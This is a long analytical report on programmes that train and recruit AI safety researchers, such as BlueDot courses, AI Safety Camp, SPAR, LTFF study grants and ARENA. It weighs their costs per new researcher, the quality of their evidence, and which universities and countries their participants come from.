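BlueDot put the cost of the 2022 course at roughly £440 a student, or about £150,000 for 342 students. That is about £1,430 for each of the 105 people who entered the field afterwards, or about £7,520 for each of the 20 whose entry is attributable to the course. The other 85 had wanted to enter the field before they applied.

The cost depends heavily on how many people BlueDot should have credited to the course.

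| Whom the course added | People | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who entered afterwards | 105 | £1,430 |
| The 20 without earlier plans, and a quarter of the other 85 | 41 | £3,670 |
| The 20 without earlier plans | 20 | £7,520 |
| Three-quarters of the 20 | 15 | £10,030 |
| The smallest majority of the 20 | 11 | £13,680 |

"Most of the 20" could mean anything from the number in the last row to nearly all of them. Even £13,680 is a small sum in this field, about what Anthropic pays a US fellow for four and a half weeks.

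The £440 is only part of what it costs to produce a researcher, however. Students gave their time unpaid, and many must have gone on to fellowships that cost far more per person. BlueDot says its alumni have gone on to MATS and several others. If a BlueDot student gets a job after MATS, both organisations can count her as a success, and a funder who added their results together would count her twice.

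BlueDot also says the course helped the 85 find useful roles sooner and do better in them, but it doesn't estimate how much sooner. If the course saved each of them three months, that would add up to about 21 extra years of work on AI safety. If most of them would have found the same jobs at the same time anyway, the benefit to them was mainly better preparation.

### The missing comparison group

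BlueDot turned down 108 applicants in 2022. It had their CVs and career plans, and could have searched for them online in 2024 as it did for its students. If 30% of the rejected applicants had also found work in AI safety, the course would look much less important than if 5% had.

No programme seems to have compared its participants with applicants it narrowly rejected. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, an outside review of 17 programmes, notes that they reject many applicants, score them and keep their contact details, so each could follow up its near misses. According to the review, every programme that mentions what would have happened without it relies on participants' own reports, and only two publish a response rate for the survey behind their results. The first criticism is slightly unfair to BlueDot, which also used its applicants' earlier plans, but BlueDot still chose and judged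 the evidence itself.

Comparing the 342 people in the course's intake with the group of 108 could have shown whether the course had a very large effect, but not whether it had the modest effect BlueDot claims. The margin of error on the difference between the groups is about ten percentage points either way, and the 20 people credited to the course are only about six percent of its intake. With a thousand people in each group, the margin would be about four points, and BlueDot's later courses are big enough for that.

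Rejected applicants also differ from accepted ones, since staff presumably turned down the people who seemed least suited to the course. Comparing only applicants just above and just below the admissions cutoff would remove most of this difference. Choosing among borderline applicants by lottery would remove nearly all of it, and would be at least as fair to them as the guesses staff have to make now.

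BlueDot asked all 450 applicants for a CV or LinkedIn profile, and most of these would name a university. Its staff could use them to count how many of the 123 had never attended an elite university. The count would need no comparison group and would be some of the best evidence available on where people in the field come from.

The study doesn't assess the quality of the 123 people's research, which would be harder to establish. Jones's review of the June 2024 round gives some idea of what students could do at the end of a course. Judges rated 56% of the submitted projects as high-quality, and 28% of all participants produced a high-quality project, up from 15% in the previous round. Jones thought that most students' ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones went from "poor" to "okay". He also wrote that hiring managers often found newcomers lacking in this skill, critical thinking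 and clear writing, and that few applicants were strong in all three. A 60-hour course probably can't do much more than this, and the students who became good researchers must have learned most of their research skills elsewhere.

### BlueDot's results since 2024

BlueDot says it had 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022, trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and had passed 10,000 in total by late 2026. It also says it has raised $71 million altogether. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact General Support 2024* (2024) records a grant of £3.87 million over two years. If BlueDot spent half of that grant in 2024 and had no other income, each student cost about £550, close to the 2022 figure.

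BlueDot Impact's claims about its trainees' later careers are hard to reconcile. In a 2025 job advertisement, it said that about 1,000 of its roughly 5,000 trainees, or 20%, worked in "high-impact jobs". On its website in late 2026, it says that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". But on the page for its technical course, it says only that "100s" of the more than 10,000 people it has trained now work on making AI go well, which would be under 10%.

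The figures must differ partly because they count different things. The 10,000 may include people who started a course but did not graduate. BlueDot also teaches biosecurity, so a high-impact job may not involve AI. The 25% cannot be the share of everyone BlueDot has trained who works in AI safety, because that would be about 2,500 people. In an October 2026 BlueDot podcast, its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, estimated that two to three thousand people in the whole world work full-time on making AI go well. BlueDot publishes the 25% without defining an impactful role. It also pays some people to change careers, and it is unclear whether living on such a grant would count.

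The 25% may also reflect admissions more than teaching. BlueDot Impact's *Is the AGI strategy course right for you*, a 2026 post about its entry course, tells people to ask themselves before applying whether they will act within six months on what they learn. According to the post, BlueDot looks for people who are already applying for jobs, going to events and building things. Many such people would have a new role within six months whether or not the teaching was good.

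The 2022 results are not a reliable guide to later students, because BlueDot now seems to choose more committed people than it did then. BlueDot credited the course for about 16% of the 2022 alumni working in the field. Applying that share to the nearly 1,000 alumni in 80,000 Hours' estimate would give about 160 entrants attributable to the course rather than 100, but 160 is probably too many.

### Whom the courses now look for

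BlueDot offered places to 76% of its applicants in 2022, but it now rejects more than half of applicants to its entry course, AGI Strategy. According to its 2026 admissions post, a CV is only part of the decision. BlueDot has rejected people from prestigious institutions who wrote three-word applications and accepted "sharp people with more modest titles" who were already taking initiative. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* lists teachers, lawyers and community organisers among recent participants. This suggests that a capable applicant from a little-known university has a fair chance of a place, although BlueDot publishes no acceptance rates by university or country that would confirm it.

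BlueDot's page for the technical course gives a different impression. It describes three kinds of student: researchers, engineers, and people early in their careers. BlueDot tells the third group, "You're at a top university or recently graduated." It invites people who don't fit the descriptions to apply anyway, but an undergraduate at an ordinary university may well conclude from that sentence that the course isn't for her. If she doesn't apply, BlueDot will have no record of her.

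The organisers publicised the 2021 round largely through mailing lists for AI safety and effective altruism groups, which mostly reached people who already knew about one or the other. By 2024 BlueDot was paying for advertisements. Jones reported that each accepted applicant cost £228 through LinkedIn and £345 through Twitter, while advertisements on Reddit produced no accepted applicants. The LinkedIn figure was about half of what BlueDot had spent per student on the course in 2022.

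Some of BlueDot's newer projects are for people much further into their careers. BlueDot Impact's *Startup studio* describes an experiment in recruiting people who have founded several companies, "rather than junior talent", to work on problems such as stockpiling protective equipment for pandemics. BlueDot had also drawn 15 founders who had each raised at least $1 million to its AGI Strategy course, and invited a few of them to work on their ideas in person. It moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026 and now offers in-person programmes for people who have decided to enter the field. The online courses remain free and open to applicants everywhere, but people who can't easily travel to California or London are likely to get less of this extra help.

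### An online course that listed its students' universities

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, ran an online summer course for undergraduates and recent graduates in 2022 and later published which universities its students attended. Woodside explains in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* that students learned machine learning first and then safety research over ten weeks, with set assignments and regular help from teaching assistants. The workload was close to full-time, and those who finished received a stipend. Most said they could not have taken part without the stipend.

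Woodside's list gives universities for 60 of the 63 students who finished. They came from 40 institutions, including Louisiana State, Zagreb and the Bandung Institute of Technology in Indonesia. Georgia Tech had the most, with six. Half of the students were in the United States, and most of the rest were in other English-speaking countries. Of the 60, 17 (28%) were at universities that the Centre for Effective Altruism had named as focus universities, so a recruiter who kept to that list would not have met the other 43.

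The course found people outside the usual campuses, but few of them were new to the subject. Nine in ten had already had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety, and 29% had completed AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar reading group.

Woodside found no significant relationship between students' grades and whether they were from the United States. Students based there were less likely than others to say the course had made them think they were a good fit for safety research. Perhaps Americans already had more chances to find out whether they were a good fit, in which case an online course would help people elsewhere most.

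Another 41 students dropped out, eight of them after plagiarising, and the list leaves out their universities. Full-time study at home may have been hardest for students with jobs or families. If these students were more often at less famous universities, the 28% would be too high for the whole intake. Woodside wrote the report soon after the course ended, when most of those who had finished it were still undergraduates and none had had time to build a research career.

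## What remote research camps have produced

Remote research camps suit people who have taken an online course but know no safety researchers, because the camps give them research experience, which fellowships such as MATS ask applicants about.

AI Safety Camp has the longest record. In 2024 Arb Research, a consultancy, estimated that 5–10% of the camp's participants plausibly become AI safety researchers, and that the camp spent $12,000 to $30,000 on each new researcher. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and Arb's directors are camp alumni.

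### How AI Safety Camp works

Linda Linsefors, a physicist by training, started the camp, which first ran in 2018. Early editions met in person, but the fourth moved online at short notice in 2020 because of the pandemic. Recent editions have all been online. Remmelt Ellen, who has helped run the camp since its early years, thinks the third and fourth editions were the weakest and says both had very little money.

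AI Safety Camp's current format dates from about 2023. Anyone with a project idea and some research experience can apply to lead a team. According to the camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, applications to lead open in September, and the organisers spend October helping applicants improve their plans. They publish the accepted projects in November, and other people then apply to join specific projects. The leads interview applicants in December and choose their own teams. The research runs from mid-January to April, and members work about ten hours a week and meet weekly as a team.

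The organisers used to judge team applicants themselves. They found this the slowest part of running the camp, and were often unsure whether an applicant suited a project that needed particular skills. Project leaders usually know whom they want to work with.

AI Safety Camp accepts research leads who are in at least the second year of a doctorate, or who have finished an earlier camp, a similar programme or a research internship. Other research experience can also count. People who want to run a campaign, for example to slow AI development, must have overseen that kind of work before or recruit someone who has. None of these requirements depends on which university an applicant attended. Applicants also have a call with an organiser and can revise their plan before the final decision, which should help people whose lecturers could not have told them what a good safety proposal looks like.

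Tristan Williams, who led a project in 2024, thought he probably had too little experience to lead one at SPAR, Kairos's remote programme. He says the camp judged him largely on his idea.

The first eight editions of AI Safety Camp had 251 participants in 74 teams. The ninth, in 2024, had 159 participants and only two organisers. The camp received about 220 applications to join teams in each year from 2022 to 2024, so more than half of the applicants to the ninth edition probably got a place. The tenth edition received 405 applications for 32 projects. If teams stayed the same size, about 40% of those applicants got in. The eleventh edition ran from January to April 2026 with 27 projects, according to Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)*.

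The camp describes its participants as people outside the San Francisco Bay Area and London, but its funding appeals don't include figures on which universities they attended. The best evidence of which countries they come from is the camp's stipends. Ellen said that for the tenth edition, the camp offered $1,000 each to 42 participants from low-income countries and turned down 81 other requests. That means about a third of the people who asked for a stipend were from low-income countries. The share among all participants was probably lower, because people in rich countries had less reason to ask.

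### What the alumni have done since

AI Safety Camp reported in 2025 that its alumni had taken 43 jobs in AI safety and founded ten organisations. At least 410 people had taken part by the end of the ninth edition, so there was about one job for every ten participants. The employers include Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI. One alumnus was a founder of BlueDot Impact, and six have worked at Apollo Research, including both founders.

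These figures come from the organisers' own records, which are incomplete. Ellen first missed two of the alumni at Apollo and found them only by checking LinkedIn profiles. By a rough count, the list has 30 jobs, 16 founders, and 11 internships and scholarships, and not all of these are in research. Three of the positions are at Pause AI and Stop AI, which campaign against AI development, and others are at organisations that train or support researchers.

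Camp projects had also received about $1.4 million in later grants. The money went to eleven of the roughly 100 projects that had run by then, and four of those eleven received about 92% of it.

| Project | Edition | Later grants |
|---|---|---|
| Policy proposals for high-risk AI | 8 | $594,000 |
| Whether advanced AI is inherently unsafe | 7 | $305,000 |
| Modelling cooperation | 3 | $240,000 |
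| Modularity (how networks divide into parts) | 6 | $125,000 |
| The other seven | 1 to 9 | $114,000 |

A heavy-tailed distribution of research value would produce this pattern, although grants reflect funders' preferences as well as the quality of the work. The second-largest sum appears to have gone to a project that Ellen himself leads, on whether advanced AI can be controlled at all. That project reasonably counts as the camp's output, but it does not show that the camp finds unknown researchers.

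Many alumni have commented on the camp's fundraising pages, and several estimate how much difference it made. Lucius Bushnaq, now at Apollo, took part in the sixth edition and thinks that without it he would probably have started working in AI safety a year or more later, and might never have done so. His project continued for two years, first on grants and then at Apollo. JJ Hepburn says the camp sped up his full-time work in the field by at least 18 months. Ariel Gil, whose AI Standards Lab began as a camp project, estimates a speedup of a year or more.

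Marcel Mir joined the camp's ninth edition soon after finishing a law degree and worked on how AI developers could disclose their training data under EU law. He calls the camp his "gate into AI governance", and when he gave this account he was about to take a job at the Center for Democracy and Technology in Brussels.

People who regretted taking part had little reason to comment on a fundraising page. Linsefors says that one participant told her the time would have been better spent on something else. Even if these estimates are accurate, most are about starting sooner. Someone who enters the field a year early because of the camp adds a year of work, but doesn't count as an entrant attributable to the camp. If most of the 43 are like Hepburn and Gil, the camp has added several dozen years of work but far fewer than 43 careers.

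### The Arb assessment

Arb surveyed former participants and tracked what they went on to do. It estimated how many researchers the camp had created, so its figure is closer than the organisers' list of jobs to a count of people who entered the field because of the camp. Its estimate of 5–10% would mean 13 to 25 researchers among the 251 people in the first eight editions.

The cost estimate depends on the number of researchers and on how much the camp spent. If the lower cost goes with the higher share, Arb's figures imply that the camp spent about $1,200 to $1,500 on each participant. The organisers' budgets for the tenth edition varied much more. A minimal version would have cost $58,000, enough to pay two organisers for four months. A full version would have cost $313,000, with a third organiser, more months of work and $185,000 in stipends. Two organisers handled about 160 people in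 the ninth edition, and the full budget assumed about that many. The table applies Arb's percentages to both budgets.

| Budget for 160 people | Cost per participant | Cost per researcher if 10% become one | If 5% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, no stipends | $360 | $3,600 | $7,300 |
| Implied by Arb's figures | $1,200–1,500 | $12,000 | $30,000 |
| Full, with stipends | $1,960 | $19,600 | $39,100 |

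The minimal version probably looks better here than it should, because it left out support for teams after their projects started, and a camp run that way might produce fewer researchers. None of the budgets counts participants' time, about 150 hours each.

BlueDot estimates that its 2022 course cost £7,520 per attributable entrant, which is below Arb's range. But the course and the camp do different things, and the same person may have gone through both. Linsefors says that some participants come to the camp from courses like BlueDot's and some go on to MATS.

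Arb's independence is doubtful because its founders had been through the camp and Arb grew out of conversations there. Ellen said that one director had therefore stayed out of the work and had appointed Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp, as the main evaluator. The other director had taken part in early editions of the camp.

The camp also paid for the report. In an online discussion of it, one commenter argued that people rarely say strongly negative things about someone who is paying them, even when they expect no further contracts. Linsefors replied that the organisers had wanted to test their own beliefs and would not have wanted Arb to hide bad news. Ellen conceded that the connections were reason enough to take the report "with a grain of salt".

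The method would also be weak if a neutral evaluator had used it, because alumni who liked the camp and stayed in the field are easier to find and more willing to answer a survey. Their guesses about what they would have done otherwise are the only evidence of the camp's effect. Funders would learn more from a follow-up of rejected applicants than from another survey of alumni, and BlueDot could do the same.

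### Was the camp worth funding?

Critics in the same discussion thought the camp had produced little research. One checked the organisers' list of papers and found only two from after 2021, one in a journal he considered second-tier and the other at a conference workshop. He called this a poor rate for a programme with around 50 participants a year.

A defender pointed out that the list had only eight papers, going back to 2018, so the rate had hardly fallen. Ellen said the organisers had never aimed at publication, and linked to about 50 outputs, many of them forum posts. The critic had read one of these posts closely and thought it a little worse than work he had done in nine weeks. He guessed that the team had spent 24 person-weeks on it. A team member put the figure at 12 to 15, and added that they were beginners who had spent much of the time learning.

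Published papers are a weak test of a programme in which beginners work ten hours a week for three months. Any benefit should appear mostly in what participants do later.

The same critic's objection to head counts is harder to answer. He argued that because impact is heavy-tailed, funders should care about the total value of what alumni produce, and Arb had only counted researchers. Linsefors accepted that this mattered and said the camp would have a serious problem if it had no very successful alumni. She named Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn, who has published a great deal since. He is a good example of a successful alumnus, but his career is weaker evidence of the camp's influence because he had been interested in AI risk since his first week at university. Bushnaq's career is stronger evidence because he says he might not have entered the field without the camp. Linsefors had asked Arb to interview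 the most successful alumni for a second report, to get their own estimates of how much the camp had mattered.

An evaluator for the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker close to the effective altruism movement, thought the camp had got worse. The evaluator looked at the proposed leads and their teams for the 2023 edition, was unenthusiastic about nearly all of them, considered funding only the few good ones, and in the end recommended against a grant. The evaluator still approved of the fund's grants to earlier camps, but thought the new leads were so much weaker that past results were a poor guide.

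Linsefors responded that the camp accepts any project with a sensible plan and a believable account of how it would reduce risk, so any one evaluator will dislike most of the list. She also noted that the evaluator's change of mind coincided with a sharp fall in funding for the whole field. Chris Leong, an alumnus who has also led a project and donated to the camp, partly agreed with the critics. He thought that newcomers to the field can't be expected to judge which projects are worth doing.

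Evidence about alumni of the 2022 edition cannot settle whether the camp declined in 2023. The largest grant sum went to a project from the 2023 edition, which is some evidence that it did not. But this was one project, and the two funded projects from the ninth edition had received only $10,000 each by early 2025.

Some objections were about Ellen, who believes that artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what people can) cannot be made safe and campaigns to stop its development. Several people said his public arguments had put them off, and one had heard others hesitate to apply because of him. Linsefors, who thinks that safe AI is probably possible, said that each organiser could accept projects independently and that Ellen had accepted none she would have rejected. Only about five of the 32 projects in the tenth edition were about stopping or pausing AI.

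Open Philanthropy also declined to fund the camp. One commenter guessed that the camp's links with protests made a grant politically impossible. Rose, who led the relevant team and had evaluated the camp, replied that its leaders' involvement in the protests was not a factor in the decision, but he did not say what the factors were.

Ellen's explanation was that the funder supported university courses and programmes that select people it regards as highly promising, and the camp was neither. He also thought his public criticism of the funder hadn't helped. He is not a neutral judge, but if he was right about the funder's priorities, a programme designed for people outside the usual campuses was at a disadvantage because of how it chose participants. Open Philanthropy did give $200,000 to the policy project that began at the 2023 camp.

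### The camp's funding since

The camp's finances collapsed with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a large donor to the field. The organisers froze $255,000 of FTX money in case its creditors reclaimed it. One staff member had to leave, and Linsefors and Ellen started the ninth edition as volunteers. They paid for the tenth mainly by crowdfunding, raising $65,500 on the website Manifund and $7,500 from other private donors. Linsefors then stopped organising because she was tired of it, and Robert Kralisch took over the technical projects. When the organisers began recruiting leads for the eleventh edition, they had no money for stipends.

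The Survival and Flourishing Fund provided more money. Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp* records a 2025 grant of $90,000, funded by the investor Jaan Tallinn, and a pledge to match up to $110,000 in donations. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen put the basic cost of the next edition at up to $126,000, including up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. He also promised to check the assumptions behind research proposals more closely, roughly as critics had asked. By a later version of the appeal, $50,000 of the match was left, so donors had presumably given about $60,000.

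That is very little by the standards of the field. Coefficient Giving's $50 million for Kairos is about 400 times the camp's basic costs, although Kairos does much more than run SPAR.

### SPAR and Apart Research

SPAR is the closest alternative to the camp, and its autumn 2025 round had about twice as many people as the camp's ninth edition. Mentors apply first with proposed projects, and mentees then apply to work on them. According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, mentees for spring 2026 applied between mid-December and mid-January and did their research from mid-February to mid-May. SPAR doesn't require research experience, and many of its mentees have none, though some projects need particular technical knowledge.

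SPAR differs from the camp mainly in who leads the projects. SPAR's mentors are generally established researchers, while a camp project may be led by a doctoral student or a former participant. An established mentor is probably more useful to a newcomer from a little-known university, because a reference from someone employers know can make up for a CV they don't recognise. But the supply of established mentors is limited, and MATS and other fellowships want them too. Linsefors argues that the camp can grow because it draws on people who would never be asked to mentor at MATS, and that its lower bar lets it find talent that more prestigious programmes miss. Some camp alumni later got into MATS, which gives this some support, but without a count it is unclear whether they are typical.

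SPAR's results are harder to isolate than the camp's, because Kairos reports about 80 placements for its programmes combined. That figure is also not directly comparable with the camp's 43. Kairos counted only placements at organisations it considers core, whereas the camp includes campaign groups and asks its alumni to report placements it has missed. Kairos's participants also entered a field with many more jobs than the camp's early alumni did. A fair comparison would use people who joined each programme in the same year and one definition of a safety role.

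Apart Research offers a still smaller first step. It runs hackathons, in which teams produce a piece of research in a few days, and a lab fellowship for people who want to take their work further. Someone who can't promise ten hours a week for three months may still be able to give up a weekend. Because entering takes so little time, the number of entrants is almost useless for judging how many researchers a hackathon produces. Better measures would be how many entries became finished papers and how many fellows were doing research a year or two later.

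AI Safety Camp publishes more about individual results than SPAR does. It names alumni's employers, lists the grants each project received, and posts what every team produced. AI Safety Camp (2025) did this for the tenth edition, whose teams produced papers and community resources and sometimes won further grants. SPAR's published figures mostly cover participation, such as the number of mentees and countries. Neither programme's headline figures include participants' universities, although applications to both would presumably show them.

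## Self-study and mid-career moves into safety research

Some people enter AI safety without a course or camp, either by teaching themselves while living on savings or a small grant, or by moving from another career. Both routes have produced people who now hold senior posts, but nobody seems to have published how often either works. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which had paid many people to study alone, said it was evaluating those grants. The fund closed in 2026, and no evaluation appears to have come out.

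People with little formal education provide the best evidence of whether a university is necessary at all. Graduates who retrain alone show only whether a degree is enough without a teacher or contacts in the field. If many experienced professionals become good researchers, recruiters who concentrate on undergraduates are missing able people because of their age as well as their university.

### Researchers without a degree

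Two of the best-known people in the field have no degree. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and did much to start the field, attended neither high school nor university. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, never finished a degree, but he soon began working among experienced researchers at Google and OpenAI, before co-founding Anthropic.

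Quentin Feuillade-Montixi writes on MATS's website that he took part in the fellowship with "no academic background", which may mean that he has no degree, or only that he had never done academic research. He then worked as a contractor for METR, testing GPT-4 before its release, and co-founded a company that built an automated system for provoking bad behaviour in AI models. Cody Rushing was still an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin when he began working with Redwood Research on AI control, which means keeping a model from doing harm even if it tries to.

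These careers are enough to refute the claim that nobody can do the work without a degree. They can't give a success rate, because that requires a count of everyone who tried. MATS's website features 13 alumni out of more than 527. If Feuillade-Montixi were the only one of the 527 without an academic background, the share would be under 0.2%. If the 13 were a fair sample, it would be nearly 8%. They are not a fair sample, since MATS presumably chose them to attract applicants, and the 527 exclude everyone who studied alone and never got into a fellowship. (MATS's breakdown of applicants by degree level could give a denominator for that one programme.)

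Yudkowsky's example is also out of date. There were no AI safety employers when he started in 2000, but someone without a degree now may be competing with hundreds of applicants for each job.

### Grants for studying alone

The Long-Term Future Fund gave donors' money to individuals and small projects, mostly on risks from AI. According to its parent organisation, EA Funds, the fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. Some paid for what the managers called "upskilling", in which the recipient did little but study. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) lists a larger grant of $60,000 for Adam Shimi to do a year of independent alignment research while moving from theoretical computer science.

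The fund's report for January 2022 to April 2023 lists dozens of grants for study and early research. The amounts varied enormously.

| Purpose | Length | Amount | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upskilling to test personal fit | 3 months | $1,000 | $330 |
| Self-study of machine learning | 6 months | $4,524 | $750 |
| Study to get into safety research, with some related projects | 12 months | $14,000 | $1,170 |
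| Upskilling in technical and general alignment | 12 months | $110,000 | $9,170 |
| Independent study of the alignment problem | 3 months | $35,625 | $11,880 |

Some recipients probably studied part-time or lived somewhere cheap. The fund's rule for setting pay must also have widened the gap. Managers commonly offered new grantees about 70% of what they would earn in industry, so someone who could have worked at Google got far more than someone with no such offer. Fund manager Oliver Habryka wanted to pay enough that talented people wouldn't all choose industry, but not so much that the grants attracted people looking for easy money without supervision. The rule makes sense for recruiting engineers, but 70% of the likely salary may not be enough to live on for a self-taught person whom no company would hire.

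When the fund published the report, readers asked how many recipients of study grants were doing useful work several years later. One, a grantmaker, said the answer would affect how often they recommended self-study. The managers replied that they had no public data. They had done some light internal checks, thought the grants were often useful, and hoped to share firmer data within a few months. They also said they had been making these grants for only a year or two, but a reader pointed out one from 2019.

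Joseph Bloom's career is the best case for the grants. Bloom has a double degree in computational biology and statistics from the University of Melbourne, which was not on Open Philanthropy's top-15 list. The fund gave Bloom $50,000 to study the internal workings of decision transformers, a kind of model that learns to act by predicting sequences of moves. Thomas Larsen, who assessed the application, thought people usually get more done inside an organisation and told Bloom to apply for jobs as well. Because there was so much competition, he expected Bloom to be turned down and thought a grant would be a good fallback. Bloom now heads the model transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute.

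Jay Bailey, an Australian, received a $79,120 grant in 2022 to work on machine learning for AI safety, and later tested frontier models at the same institute. But nobody can tell from the two men's careers how much the grants added, because both also went through MATS. Bailey says he got much further in hiring processes after MATS than before it, and Bloom had taken the ARENA engineering course before he applied for his grant.

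Sempere (2021) came closest to an outside check in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. He searched online for the results of 23 grants and judged that 11 had gone as well as expected or better and six had disappointed. He found very little about the other six. He described this as a 30 to 40% success rate, although by his own figures the successful grants made up 48% of the total number and 40% of the money. The grants also funded YouTube videos and a community centre in Moscow, so this isn't a success rate for study grants.

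One of Sempere's observations does apply to self-study. Grantees with experience of the work they proposed did much better than the others. He suggested that people may do best when they first work unpaid, show that they can do the work, and then get funding. That would make sense for a funder, but it favours people who can afford to work unpaid.

He kept his judgements of most individuals private, because publicly judging that someone had failed could hurt a person who had taken a reasonable risk. The same concern may help explain why the fund published so little. In 2022–23, 52 grantees asked it not to write publicly about their grants, most of which were for $30,000 or less.

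The Long-Term Future Fund's managers said in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they were stepping back, though some will keep making grants part-time elsewhere. The replacement, EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million. Individuals can apply, but EA Funds argues that the field already has plenty of ways to develop people and too few new organisations, so grants for study alone will probably be harder to get.

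### The risks of working without a mentor

A beginner working alone can easily study the wrong things. Larsen had been teaching himself infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of reasoning under deep uncertainty, because he liked mathematics. He writes on MATS's website that he had no view about which parts of alignment mattered, and that he learned more than three times as fast in the fellowship. Infra-Bayesianism may have been a good subject for somebody, since the fund paid another person $4,400 to study it, but Larsen had no way to tell.

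Many people who study alone also don't finish. TARA is a part-time course that teaches ARENA's material in Saturday sessions. In TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline*, 19 participants estimated their chance of completing that material alone at 41.8% on average, and nine of them put it at 30% or lower. These were guesses by people who had just finished the course and presumably liked it, but they knew how hard the work was.

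Even a person who finishes her self-study and does good work alone has nobody to vouch for her. According to MATS Research's interviews about hiring, employers trust direct experience of working with a candidate, or a reference from a researcher they know, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. One interviewee said that "every professor says their students are brilliant", so a professor's letter helps less than a student might think.

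Fund managers disagreed about independent work in a discussion hosted by the Long-Term Future Fund (2020). Adam Gleave thought it was hard to do great work alone, and wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. He did see a use for short grants, because employers avoid risky hires and a few months of independent work can give someone a portfolio to show them. Asya Bergal was more enthusiastic, and agreed with a commenter that entry-level jobs were so competitive that rejection was weak evidence about a person's ability.

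The same commenter pointed out that the founders of the first AI safety organisations had no AI safety mentors either. That is true, but it has the same weakness as the example of Yudkowsky, since it leaves out the founders who got nowhere. Gleave's position has become stronger since 2020 because there are now far more fellowships, which offer supervision and a reference as well as money. Bergal's argument still holds for people who can't get into one.

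Isolation is a problem too, particularly far from London and San Francisco. *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI Safety folk* describes a survey of 37 people in Australia and New Zealand, 17 of whom already worked in the field. Two-thirds reported some loneliness. The career barriers they rated included a lack of mentors and well-paid local jobs.

### What would-be researchers said they lacked

AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped newcomers, surveyed people interested in the field in early 2021. Linda Linsefors, who started AI Safety Camp, worked on the survey and tried to distribute it as widely as possible. She estimated from the timing of the answers that half of the respondents came from the audience of Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI alignment.

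*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* compares survey answers from people in industry and academia, including 89 from industry and 31 from academia on what would help them. Industry workers mostly wanted jobs, internships, fellowships and something to impress employers, while academics were more interested in reading lists, overviews and project ideas. The analyst was surprised that academics worried less about funding. A simple explanation is that a doctoral student can often use an existing stipend to work on AI safety, while an engineer would have to give up a salary.

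In AI Safety Support's *AI Safety Career Bottlenecks Survey Responses Responses*, Linsefors answered some of the requests people had made. They had asked for experienced collaborators, courses with hard problem sets, a community, and enough money to leave their day jobs. When one person wanted jobs with lower education requirements that could lead to research, Linsefors replied that this was exactly what a doctorate was, and that research engineering jobs had lower official requirements but fierce competition. To another who wanted decent pay and job security, she answered that junior researchers generally didn't get security, and that people who needed it should take a well-paid job elsewhere and save.

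Working from memory, she also estimated that somewhere between 20% and 70% of respondents had wanted help that already existed. Even 20% would mean that some people needed only a link. A student at Stanford would probably have heard about that help from a friend in the local group.

### ARENA and other help for career changers

ARENA is a free-standing engineering course, held in person in London, that teaches people to build, train and test the kind of models that safety researchers study. Its three main weeks cover interpretability, reinforcement learning and model evaluations. An optional first week covers the basics, and the final week is for a project. Applicants take a coding test and then an interview. ARENA says they don't need academic seniority but must show real engagement with AI safety.

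It published reports on both of its 2025 rounds.

| | April–May 2025 | September–October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | About 350 | About 280 |
| Offers | 33 | 31 |
| Participants | 28 | 27 |
| Held or were studying for a doctorate | 11 | 7 |
| Software engineers | 4 | 6 |
| Already worked as alignment researchers | 8 | 1 |
| Confirmed full-time safety work at the end | 8 | 4 |
| Weeks needed to learn the material alone (participants' average estimate) | 9.3 | 10.8 |

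The autumn round had a broader mix of people, including three data scientists, a cybersecurity practitioner and 11 current or recent students as well as the software engineers. The youngest participant was 18. The oldest was 53 and had worked in software development, management consulting and academia. Both thought they had met their goals.

The job figures are less impressive than they look. ARENA says that most of the eight people with confirmed work after the spring round already had their offers before the course began and took it to prepare. Some of the offers were for doctorates. On the last day of the autumn round, 23 of the 27 were applying for jobs or planning to, but a survey taken then can't show how many succeeded. A later follow-up, like the one BlueDot did of its 2022 students, would be much more informative.

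ARENA's other results are participants' self-ratings. In the autumn, average confidence rose from 3.7 to 6.1 out of 10 in interpretability and from 4.2 to 7.0 in evaluations. Some participants said they had overrated themselves at the start because they didn't know how much there was to learn, so the true gains may be larger. ARENA (2025) also lists Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute among places where alumni have worked, but gives no numbers.

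ARENA advertises mainly on 80,000 Hours' job board, in AI safety chat groups and through its own mailing list, to reach people who already know something about AI safety. The course can help a software engineer who has been reading about AI safety for a year, but it is unlikely to reach an equally good engineer who has never heard of the field.

Successif, a non-profit, also advises mid-career professionals who want to move into work on AI risk. BlueDot's career transition grants offer them money and mentoring, according to a job notice on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* for someone to run the grants. BlueDot doesn't seem to have published what the recipients went on to do.

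### Which skills carry over

Software engineering experience probably carries over best to safety research. MATS Research found that employers want people who can find their way around large codebases and judge how carefully to write code, depending on how long it has to last. Interviewees also said that experienced engineers get much more out of AI coding tools, because they notice when a model has designed something badly, while juniors often accept it. If the interviewees are right, these tools have made experience more valuable.

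The safety jobs that most need senior engineers are often closed to outsiders. AI companies separate research on safety methods from the work of building those methods into products, and they fill many of the product jobs with their own engineers, who already know the systems. An engineer from a bank would have a better chance at a non-profit or in a research job at a company, though she would also need to show some research ability.

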